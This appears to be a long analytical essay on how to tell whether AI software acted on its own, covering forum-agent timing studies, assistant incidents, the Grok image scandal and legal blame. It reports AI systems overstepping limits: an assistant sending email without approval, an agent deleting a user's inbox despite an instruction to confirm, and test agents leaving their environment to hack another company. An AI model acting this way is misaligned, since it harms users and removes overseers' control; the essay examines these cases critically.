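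The results support the theory, but they apply only partly to software that interrupts people. The ratings stayed near the bottom of the scales, so most participants were far from believing that an alarm clock had intentions. The experiments varied *what* a thing would do, whereas a hidden trigger mostly makes it hard to know *when* software will act. Participants also weren't interrupted while doing something else. The paid-prediction study suggests that the effect might be stronger in someone who has to anticipate what an agent will do, such as its operator, than in someone who swipes a notification away.

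Who makes the first move may matter less than the theory suggests. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) had 53 people make head movements with a robot. The robot led for about half of them, and the person led for the rest. People did not rate the robot as more humanlike when it led, or when it moved out of step with them. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants also knew from their instructions that the robot would lead, so they had no reason to wonder what triggered its movements.

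### When a chatbot takes the lead

More recent studies cover AI systems that take the initiative, though few examine intentions directly. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 11 of 22 participants said a chatbot called Day sometimes felt as if it "had its own agenda", largely because it kept asking questions. One complained that it changed the subject "every 5 answers", which sounds more like the result of a rule than an agenda. Participants also thought its programming limited what it could do, so they could suspect it of having aims while still seeing it as software.

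Harari and Amir studied how people at work react to help they didn't request. In their first experiment, 761 American employees imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help, while others read that a message from it had popped up, beginning "Hey, let me help you with this". Unrequested help felt more threatening to people's sense of being competent and independent, and made them less willing to accept it. This also happened when the helper was a human colleague. A second experiment, with 571 people, compared software that offered help with software that went ahead and provided it, and found no significant difference in how threatening people found the two.

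This result is surprising because acting without permission takes more control from the user than making an offer. Perhaps both imply the same low opinion of the user's work. People may react as though someone had formed that opinion, but the experiments didn't measure whether they believed the software had one. Participants were also reading about a pop-up, and might have reacted differently to a useful one.

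*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested a working assistant that started a conversation after people had scrolled past about 20 items in a feed. They rated its initiative as fairly acceptable, at 5.61 out of 7, and felt no less in control than people who started the chat themselves. The assistant made remarks such as "Your feed is 70% food" and offered choices, but changed nothing until the user clicked. Earlier in the research, two participants compared a more eager version to "someone looking over my shoulder". People browsing a feed also have less reason than employees to take an offer of help as criticism. Software can act unasked without making people feel they have lost control, at least when little is at stake and they make the decisions that follow.

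### Workout Buddy and forgotten consent

A user may agree to a feature and still not recognise it when it starts. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes how a "relentlessly chirpy British voice" began to praise him through his headphones while he exercised at the gym. He had not called Siri or pressed a button. The voice came from Workout Buddy, an Apple fitness feature he had apparently agreed to on a screen he clicked through while updating his phone.

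Workout Buddy was therefore not strictly default-on for Selland, because Apple had asked for his consent. But he had agreed while trying to finish an update, and when he heard the voice later, during a workout, he no longer connected the two. He spent much of his next few workouts searching the menus on his iPhone, and asking Siri only confused him further. He found the setting in the Workout app on his watch, where he had to turn the feature off separately for each type of exercise, so turning it off for weightlifting left it on for the elliptical trainer.

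Selland jokingly calls the voice "his presence" and an uninvited "coach", but he blames Apple's product decisions and the industry's need to justify its spending on AI. His essay is one annoyed customer's account and isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an off switch is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to turn off.

### How many people turn AI off

Mozilla provides rare figures on what users do when AI features are easier to turn off. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) writes that his plans for AI in Mozilla's Firefox browser caused a backlash when he became the company's chief executive. Mozilla then quickly released AI Controls, which let people turn off some or all of the browser's AI features. In the months after the launch, about 1 per cent of users turned AI off completely and 3 per cent turned off particular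 features.

Perhaps most users are content. Those who turned off particular features seem to have chosen carefully, since they were more likely to reject features that felt like generative AI, while most people found translation useful. The controls were also well publicized, and one setting could turn everything off, which is easier than turning off Workout Buddy for each exercise separately. Some users may have had little to object to, because a translation tool that waits for a click doesn't interrupt them.

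But most people may leave settings as they find them. The percentages don't measure how many users knew about the controls or had noticed any AI in Firefox. Someone who dislikes a feature can also ignore it or switch to another browser, and neither counts as turning AI off. Enzor-DeMeo himself warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59 per cent of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. The survey is weak evidence about Firefox, since a person can distrust AI companies and still want a web page translated.

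The figures fit both contentment and inertia, and both explanations are probably partly right. They are better evidence that few users objected strongly enough to look for the switch than that the rest had made a choice. To separate the two explanations, Mozilla could turn the features off for a randomly chosen half of new users and tell everyone where the controls are. If nearly everyone in both groups kept the setting they started with, the default would explain most of the result. If most of the users who started with the features off turned them on, the low number of opt-outs would look much more like approval.

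## How to tell whether software acted on its own

Finding out why an assistant sent a particular message requires evidence about that message. An experiment on default settings could explain only how users behave in general. The message itself is seldom enough, because a timer, a person's instruction and a model's own choice can all produce the same sentence. The chatbot's explanation may be invented, as with ChatGPT's question about high school. Records the software keeps while running are more useful, and each of the four questions requires a different kind of record.

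| Question | Best evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | A log of the time and the trigger | Some software records a timer's instruction as if the user had typed it |
| Who set the goal | The user's requests, the system prompt and any instruction files, as they stood at the time | A goal such as "keep my inbox tidy" leaves a lot for the model to fill in |
| Who chose the steps | A record of every action, to compare with the written instructions | An action that matches no instruction may still follow from a vague one |
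| What it could change without approval | The permissions in force, and a record of what the user approved | "Ask me first" is only an instruction, and the model can fail to follow it |

A log is the most direct evidence if it separates what people typed from what software sent. In April 2026, OpenClaw's heartbeat messages reached the model without that distinction, so someone reading the raw conversation might have concluded that the owner was asking for updates at three in the morning. For most commercial products, the company holds the logs and chooses what to release. Snap, for example, released very little about My AI's one-second Story.

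Permissions can show that software did not take an action. If an assistant had no means of sending email on Tuesday, something else sent Tuesday's email. But if it did have permission, that shows only that it could have sent the email.

When there is no log, timing can help show whether software acted on its own. Meta AI offered a camera exactly one hour after the Facebook post it answered, which matches Meta's published rule so closely that coincidence is unlikely.

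The best test of who chose the steps is to run the agent again with one instruction changed. Suppose an agent has emailed a client without being asked, and its instruction file includes the line "be proactive". An investigator could restore the inbox to its state before the email, block outgoing mail, and run the agent 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. If the agent tries to send the email in 15 of the first set and 2 of the second, the line explains most of what happened. A single run of each would show little, because a model's output varies between runs. The investigator also needs the same version of the model, which the company may have replaced by then.

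### Moltbook's religion

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Within three days, agents appeared to have discussed their own consciousness, turned against humanity and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Its beliefs drew on crustaceans and the shedding of shells, and its founding post read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." News organisations around the world covered the forum, and some people cited it as evidence that machines were developing minds.

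On 31 January, a breach forced the forum offline. Researchers at the security company Wiz had found that anyone could read its database without a password. The database held access keys for about 1.5 million claimed agents, which belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts, an average of about 88 each. Most of the claimed agents seem never to have posted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found posts from only 120,811 accounts in the forum's first 40 days.

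These numbers make the forum look less like a society of independent machines, but they show only who owned the agents. One person could run 88 agents on timers without ever telling them what to write, while another could dictate every word of a single agent's posts. Anyone who copied one of the exposed keys, which work like passwords, could also have posted in an agent's name.

Moltbook's own instruction files explain some of what the agents wrote about. Visitors noticed agents talking fondly about "my human", a theme that appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the shutdown. A file that Moltbook supplied to agents suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today". The idea therefore came from the forum's operators rather than the agents, and the agents' owners had not necessarily asked for such posts.

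### Measuring the gaps between posts

The researcher Ning Li tried to distinguish prompted posts from unprompted ones by looking at when accounts posted. At first, Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. An agent that follows such a timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person gives instructions at irregular times, depending on when they are awake, bored or have an idea.

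Li measured evenness with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from the mean. Dividing it by the mean makes it fair to compare accounts that post often with accounts that post rarely.

The timing of an account's posts can suggest whether a person is prompting it. One measure of how irregular the timing is, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. An account with gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours has a mean gap of 4.0 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.07 hours, so its coefficient is about 0.02. A second account, with gaps of 0.1, 14, 0.4 and 1.5 hours, has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 5.8 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.45. Of the two, only the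 second looks as if a person might be prompting it.

Li counted accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced. The data covered 55,932 accounts over fourteen days, but only 9,838 had the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.0.

Li also traced six viral themes to the accounts that first posted them. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with accounts that scored above 1.0, and the account that founded Crustafarianism scored above 2.0. Hostility to humans began with an account that scored 0.88, in the middle band. The accounts that first mentioned secret languages and "my human" had posted too little to classify. None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

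The absence of autonomous accounts is weak evidence, because if only 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random will include none about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The high score of the religion's founder is stronger evidence, though it describes the account's habits over many posts and not the one post that mattered.

Even if a person did prompt that post, they could have typed anything from the full text of the announcement to "post something funny". In the second case, the person started the action and the model came up with the church, the claw and the 63 seats. Language models readily produce absurd humour, which Li took as a sign of a human writer. The prompt would show how much of the post the person wrote, and the owner of the account may still have it.

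### Can timing reveal a human hand?

Regular timing is good evidence that nobody prompted each post, although, as Li acknowledges, a person could schedule their prompts. But it isn't evidence that the agent chose its own goal. An agent that follows a file's instructions to visit Moltbook every four hours, and its suggestion to write about its human, would still score very high for autonomy based on timing. Timing therefore helps answer only the first of the four questions.

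Irregular timing is much weaker evidence that a person was involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts that were still active near the end of their study. The typical gap between these accounts' actions was under four minutes, and one account took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human could do by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li's final analysis used only posts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But Zerhoudi and colleagues' results show that a program that works in bursts and then stops can look erratic. A person presumably set up that program, but that is different from prompting each of its posts.

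An agent on a fixed timer can also post unevenly because it doesn't have to post at every check. If it checks the forum every four hours and posts at random on a fraction *p* of those checks, its coefficient of variation in the long run will be the square root of 1 − *p*. An agent that posts at half of its checks will score 0.71, and to score below 0.5 it has to post at more than three-quarters of them. Li's method would therefore put many unprompted agents in the middle band, which suggests that 15.3 per cent is too low. But such an agent should score above 1.0 only by chance, so this problem alone wouldn't inflate the number of accounts classed as human-influenced.

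Two events during the study could have inflated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts. One was on 5 February, when Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes, as Zerhoudi and colleagues established from archived copies of the file. An agent that followed the schedule exactly and posted at every check might have five gaps of four hours followed by twenty of 30 minutes. Its coefficient would be 1.17, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

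The other event was the shutdown, which Li says lasted 44 hours. It may have lasted longer, because the start and end times Li gives are almost 68 hours apart. An agent with nine gaps of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.5, slightly higher than the erratic account in the worked example. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. The overall proportion of autonomous accounts evidently depends a good deal on the dates, because when Li repeated the analysis on shorter stretches of the data, it ranged from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent after it.

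### Two attempts to check the method

Li had no set of posts whose origin was known, so Li looked for support for the timing method in the content of the posts. An AI model rated every post on nine features, such as how promotional and how natural it was, and Li combined several of these ratings into a score for human influence. If timing and content both detect human influence, they should tend to pick out the same accounts.

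The content scores give the timing method almost no support, because the two were barely associated. Their Cramér's V was 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The association between timing and the kind of X account that owned the agent, such as one with no followers, was also 0.04. Li describes the signals as converging in the discussion but calls them separate dimensions of behaviour in the methods section, which fits the numbers better. The content score may well be at fault rather than the timing method, since an agent can write an advertisement unprompted and a person can dictate something natural.

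Li relied mainly on the restart as evidence that the method worked. Of the accounts that came back early, the method classified 87.7 per cent as human-influenced based on their timing. But Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to set up access again by hand. Even an agent that had run for days without a prompt could not return until its owner noticed and logged in. Coming back early is therefore a sign of an attentive owner. Attentive owners may also write more prompts, but some of them probably restored the connection and then let the agent run on its timer. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown also had a very long gap in its record, which by itself would raise its score.

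The comparison uses a confusing baseline. Li compares the 87.7 per cent with 36.9 per cent of accounts in general, although the study's main result gives 54.8 per cent as the share of human-influenced accounts. Both baseline figures are the proportion of accounts above 1.0, but they come from different stages of the work. The earlier figure, 36.9 per cent, covers 7,807 accounts from the first ten days, each with at least three posts. For the later one, Li extended the data to fourteen days, required five posts and left out the timing of comments. Measured against the later figure, the early returners' lead is 33 percentage points instead of 51, which is still large but open to the same objections.

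Li finished the study in under three weeks, with a lot of help from AI tools, and warned that errors might remain. The study gives good reason to doubt that machines spontaneously invented the religion, but it doesn't establish how much of Moltbook people wrote. Researchers could test the method fairly easily by running a few dozen agents, prompting half of them by hand, leaving the rest on timers and checking whether the method can tell the two groups apart.

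### What happened when the instructions changed

Moltbook also allowed something close to a rerun with a different prompt. Its agents regularly fetched their instructions from the forum's server, so when the operators edited a file, thousands of agents received the new version. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of three instruction files and found six changes during the study period, three of which preceded large drops in activity.

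| Change to the files | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what new agents could do in their first 24 hours (8 February) | 32.9 actions on the first day | 4.0 |
| Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community (14 February) | 24,055 posts a day about cryptocurrency there | 4,167 |
| New checklist, with a warning not to post "just because it's been a while" (about 1 March) | 33,868 posts a day on the forum | 17,616 |

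The researchers conclude that much of the agents' behaviour follows from these files. The evidence for this varies. The limits on new agents may have worked because the server refused further actions, rather than because the agents followed the files. The ban on cryptocurrency promotion looks less effective after allowing for a general fall in posting at the time. Cryptocurrency's share of all posts in that community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. The new checklist changed several things at once, and the study covered only four days after the archived copy appeared. No group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison.

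Including a step in the checklist doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it. The checklist made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, yet agents took part in 13.1 per cent of discussions of their posts before the change and 12.7 per cent after it. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that four days was too short for the change to take effect. They attribute the habits that persisted through all six changes, such as a flattering tone, to the underlying model.

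Anyone investigating a single agent should look beyond its owner, who may have installed Moltbook's instructions once without knowing that the forum could later rewrite them. The log on the owner's computer would show that the agent followed a file, but investigators would need the version it fetched that day to know what the file contained.

### Actions that the owner did not approve

In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was testing Instinct, a personal assistant that could use her email. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her public statement that the assistant "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She called this "a little naughty" and disconnected her email.

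The email is less dramatic than the founding of a religion, but it is better evidence of real autonomy. The missing approval was Stanton's, so she was in a good position to know that she hadn't given it. According to *Incident 1674* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the company behind Instinct later said it had made changes to prevent some actions, which suggests that the software had been able to take them.

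Her account answers only the fourth question, about what the software could change without approval. An incoming message, a timer or something she had said earlier might have triggered the email. The goal might have come from a broad request such as "help me keep up with my inbox". *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) describes Instinct as contacting users unprompted from the start to tell them what it could do, so the trigger need not have been a request that day. The company may also have meant the assistant to ask first, and the approval step may have failed. The missing approval would then be a fault, but the software would still have sent the email without anyone's consent. The company's log of the model's input and actions should show which of these happened.

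Other users had a complaint that sounds worse but may involve less autonomy. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that Instinct kept and summarised emails after users had withdrawn its access. The AI Downside reports that one of them, Claire Vo, received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her Google account. When she asked about it, the chatbot said it had stored her emails for later searches. A chatbot's account of itself needs checking, but stored copies would explain the summary without any new access. Withdrawing a permission stops software from fetching more data but doesn't delete the data it already has. This is a serious privacy problem, but the assistant need not have found a way back into her account.

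Instruction files were central to an earlier case, involving OpenClaw. Summer Yue, a director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, asked an agent to help with her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Yue said that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real one was so large that it set off *compaction*, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue working. She said that her instruction to confirm got lost in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to somebody who suggested that other instructions had encouraged the agent to be proactive. She said that she had already deleted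 every such line she could find, and added, "Maybe I missed something."

Yue was looking in the right places. She had started the agent and given it the job, the software chose the deletions, and its permissions allowed them. The request to confirm was only a sentence in the conversation, and once that was gone, nothing else held the agent back. If Yue was right, the agent that Windows Central said "went rogue" had stopped receiving the instruction it appeared to defy. She could test this by running the agent on a copy of the inbox, several times with the instruction where compaction could remove it and several times with it where it would survive. A lost instruction would explain why the agent didn't ask, but either way it had a great deal of real autonomy, because it chose and carried out the deletions without approval.

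METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems the month before. When the incident first became public, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for "more transparency". Outsiders could not judge how much the agents had done by themselves until an independent evaluator examined the evidence. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted with government websites in unexpected ways, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI had not foreseen this behavior, but a model can surprise its makers by following an instruction too literally as well as by choosing a new goal.

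### The outages of November 2026

After a year of incidents like these, people had some reason to suspect AI when other systems failed. On 11 November 2026, a worldwide outage at Microsoft interrupted email and other services, including Copilot. Problems followed at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes social media as full of annoyance, jokes and conspiracy theories. The Week ran an article by Mathis (2026) under the headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, which presupposes that AI was behind the outages.

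The companies reported no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, and the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of either. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. There was some reason for suspicion, since hackers had also breached an unclassified system at the CIA, and officials can be wrong in the first days after a failure. But failures at several large organisations in the same week are weak evidence of a single cause, because big computer systems fail fairly often for unrelated reasons, and people and journalists pay more attention to the next failure after a dramatic first one.

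Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that the outages made people realise how much they depended on systems they don't fully understand, and gave them "a sense of helplessness". According to the three-factor theory of Epley and colleagues, people who feel this way are more inclined to see a mind at work. One person's impression can't confirm the theory, and someone who blames "AI" may mean badly written code rather than a machine with intentions.

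AI can contribute to an outage indirectly. AI tools are finding more security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before hackers can use them, but rushed patches can cause new faults. If one brings down a bank's website, an AI tool may have found the original flaw, but the bank's staff decided when to install the patch and how much to test it first. To show that an AI agent caused the outage, an investigator would need more specific evidence, such as a record of the agent making the faulty change and of whether anyone approved it.

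## Who is held responsible when the software seems to have acted

People often decide whom to blame before anyone has examined the logs. They tend to blame whoever seems to have chosen the harmful act, so if customers think an AI brought down their bank's website, they may be less angry with the manager who approved a rushed patch. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, people thought the characters they credited with more Agency deserved more punishment.

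People can blame the software more without blaming its maker less. If a child breaks someone's window, the owner may be angry with the child and still expect the parents to pay. The law can also hold a company responsible whatever the public thinks of its product.

### Grok's "apology"

On 28 December 2025, a user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a sexualised image of two young girls. The software generated the image and posted it publicly on X. Around the same time, strangers were replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress the women, and the resulting images appeared in the public replies.

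Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reports that a user then asked the chatbot to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The resulting note was addressed to "Dear Community", expressed deep regret, called the image "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Another request, for "a defiant non-apology", produced a note with the same greeting that called the image "just pixels" and suggested that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should "maybe log off". Other users asked for the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from Star Wars.

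Neither note was evidence of what xAI thought or planned to do, because a language model can produce either one on request. If a person had written both, readers would wonder which one was sincere.

Several news organisations nevertheless reported Grok's output as an admission. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects the headlines, including Newsweek's "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Reuters attributed an explanation about safeguard lapses to Grok, and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, a phrase that isn't in the apology and presumably came from another reply. Reuters received the automatic response "Legacy Media Lies" when it asked xAI itself for comment.

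On 2 January, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported finding no official acknowledgement from xAI, X's safety team or Musk. Its first sentence said that Grok had "admitted" to generating the images, although the article explained that a user had requested Grok's apology.

Readers of these headlines could reasonably have concluded that someone at xAI had found the fault and was fixing it. But Wired reporters, quoted by Techdirt, later counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

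The Present Age argues that Grok can't apologise because it isn't sentient, but the case against the headlines doesn't depend on sentience. Only someone with authority to speak for a company can apologise or promise a remedy on its behalf. A junior employee at xAI is sentient, but a reporter wouldn't treat a note the employee wrote at a stranger's request as the company's position.

Mistaking a chatbot's text for a commitment can also affect people the chatbot has harmed. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, recalled that Grok acknowledged her lack of consent and promised to stop producing images of her. It then produced more images, which were more explicit. The promise was only text, and there is no sign that it changed what the software would do for the next user who asked. The PBS reporter said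 St. Clair had "sued Grok", although the defendant was presumably the company.

X's first official response blamed users instead. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X's safety team did not apologize for how Grok worked and warned that people who prompted it to make illegal material could lose their accounts and face legal consequences. Musk gave a similar warning in reply to a post that compared blaming Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026).

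Users deserved blame, since they started each request and chose its aim. But Grok, unlike a pen, drew the pictures and published them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk Is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* objects that X's response treated Grok as a neutral tool and put all the responsibility on its users. xAI had decided what kinds of request Grok would accept and that its replies would appear in public. Comparing Grok to a pen and describing it as sorry both hide those decisions.

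It is unclear how much the headlines helped xAI, because nobody seems to have measured whom ordinary readers blamed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still addressed the company directly. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) quotes him urging xAI "to take immediate action". In mid-January, X announced that Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress where such images were illegal.

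### One account for two voices

Reporters had some reason to take posts from Grok's account seriously, because xAI had used it for company statements six months earlier. On 8 July 2025, the chatbot posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that a message on the same account that evening began "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok".

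A longer statement followed late that Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes the apology to the xAI team, which blamed an update that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that xAI traced the fault to outdated instructions in the system prompt and removed them. The explanation may have been incomplete or self-serving, but it came from people who could inspect the system and change it.

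Some outlets credited xAI's apology to its chatbot, Grok. The radio station KOST ran the headline *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025), although the statement it quoted used "we" and referred to "@grok" in the third person. In *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, Ha (2025) wrote for TechCrunch that the chatbot had apologised, but had to work out from the content who was speaking, and added that the apology posts "appear to be an official statement from xAI".

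The word "we" is no longer a reliable clue either. According to Futurism, Ars Technica spotted the chatbot using it in one of its replies about the January images. Readers who had learned in July that the account spoke for xAI would have been misled by that reply, and anyone who then learned to ignore the account might miss xAI's next real statement. The confusion can help a company, which gets the benefit of an apology without making any promise. There is no evidence that xAI planned this, but it could avoid the problem by never posting its own statements from the chatbot's account.

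### Air Canada's chatbot

In court, a company might try to avoid responsibility by treating its chatbot as a separate party. The best-known example began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot's answer indicated that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

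Moffatt bought the tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada wouldn't pay, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the company was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

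Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

The airline's argument covered human representatives as well as chatbots, and would have excused the airline from answering for what its own staff told customers. The phrase about a separate legal entity is the tribunal's description of that argument, though people often retell the case as one in which the airline claimed that its chatbot had acted on its own. The airline gave no reasons for its argument and no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to consider whether greater autonomy would have made a difference.

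The chatbot probably had very little autonomy. It answered a question, and Moffatt decided what to do with the answer. A small-claims ruling carries limited weight elsewhere, and because this one was based on negligence, a company that had carefully tested its chatbot might have had a better defence.

The ruling against Air Canada doesn't imply that Grok's apology was xAI's, so it is consistent with the criticism of the Grok headlines. A company can be responsible for a sentence without having meant it. Air Canada never adopted the refund policy that its chatbot described, but it was liable because it had carelessly given a customer false information. Similarly, xAI might bear some responsibility for a false promise to St. Clair, even though the promise was no evidence of what anyone at xAI intended.

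### When the software really did choose

Software that chooses its own steps gives a company a more plausible excuse, because perhaps nobody at the company chose the harmful act. California has barred the simplest version of this excuse since January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot defend a civil case by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

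Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a way to ensure that somebody answers for harm caused by AI. The law bars companies from arguing that an agent caused the harm by itself, a prohibition the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted". It does not make companies automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it wasn't foreseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

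Foreseeability is central to the suit that California Attorney General Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

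California doesn't deny that the agents were autonomous. The state says there were about 700 of them and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack, but none to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. OpenAI therefore started the activity and set the goal, while the agents chose a route that nobody had approved.

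According to the complaint, OpenAI was at fault because it removed protections from its experimental models, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. On this argument, the agents' autonomy makes OpenAI's position worse, because a company that knows its software finds its own way to a goal has more reason to control where the software can go.

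The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. It alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money and profits gained through them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

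No court has decided these allegations. In a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It did not use the agents' autonomy as an excuse.

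The claim that every laboratory has the problem could work against the companies, because a familiar danger is easier to foresee. Four days before California sued, several nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which models allegedly "acted without human intervention", including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups evidently see no conflict between describing software as autonomous and blaming its maker.

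### Experiments on blame

Courts apply legal tests, but jurors, customers and journalists also rely on ordinary intuitions about who caused what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on these intuitions with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story about an AI that hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how far it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

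In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI works out by itself that hacking a bank is the best way to do it. On average, participants gave the AI 78 and Brown 45 for blame, and the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied the AI's autonomy. When Brown explicitly ordered the hacking, he scored 87 for blame and the AI scored 47. When he asked only for money and the AI chose the method, his score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. When he only told the AI about his political ambitions and it chose the goal as well, the scores were almost the same, at 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI.

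Participants moved much of the blame to the AI once it chose how to reach the goal, and the choice of goal hardly mattered. Oddly, a man who only talked about his ambitions received as much blame as one who asked for money. Participants may have thought he should have been more careful, or been reluctant to excuse the only human in the story completely.

The third experiment swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instruction and a human doing the hacking. Comparing its results with those of the second experiment shows how much blame a human and an AI each received in the same role.

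| Part in the story | Blame when a human plays it | Blame when an AI plays it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses hacking as the way to get money | 94 | 74 |

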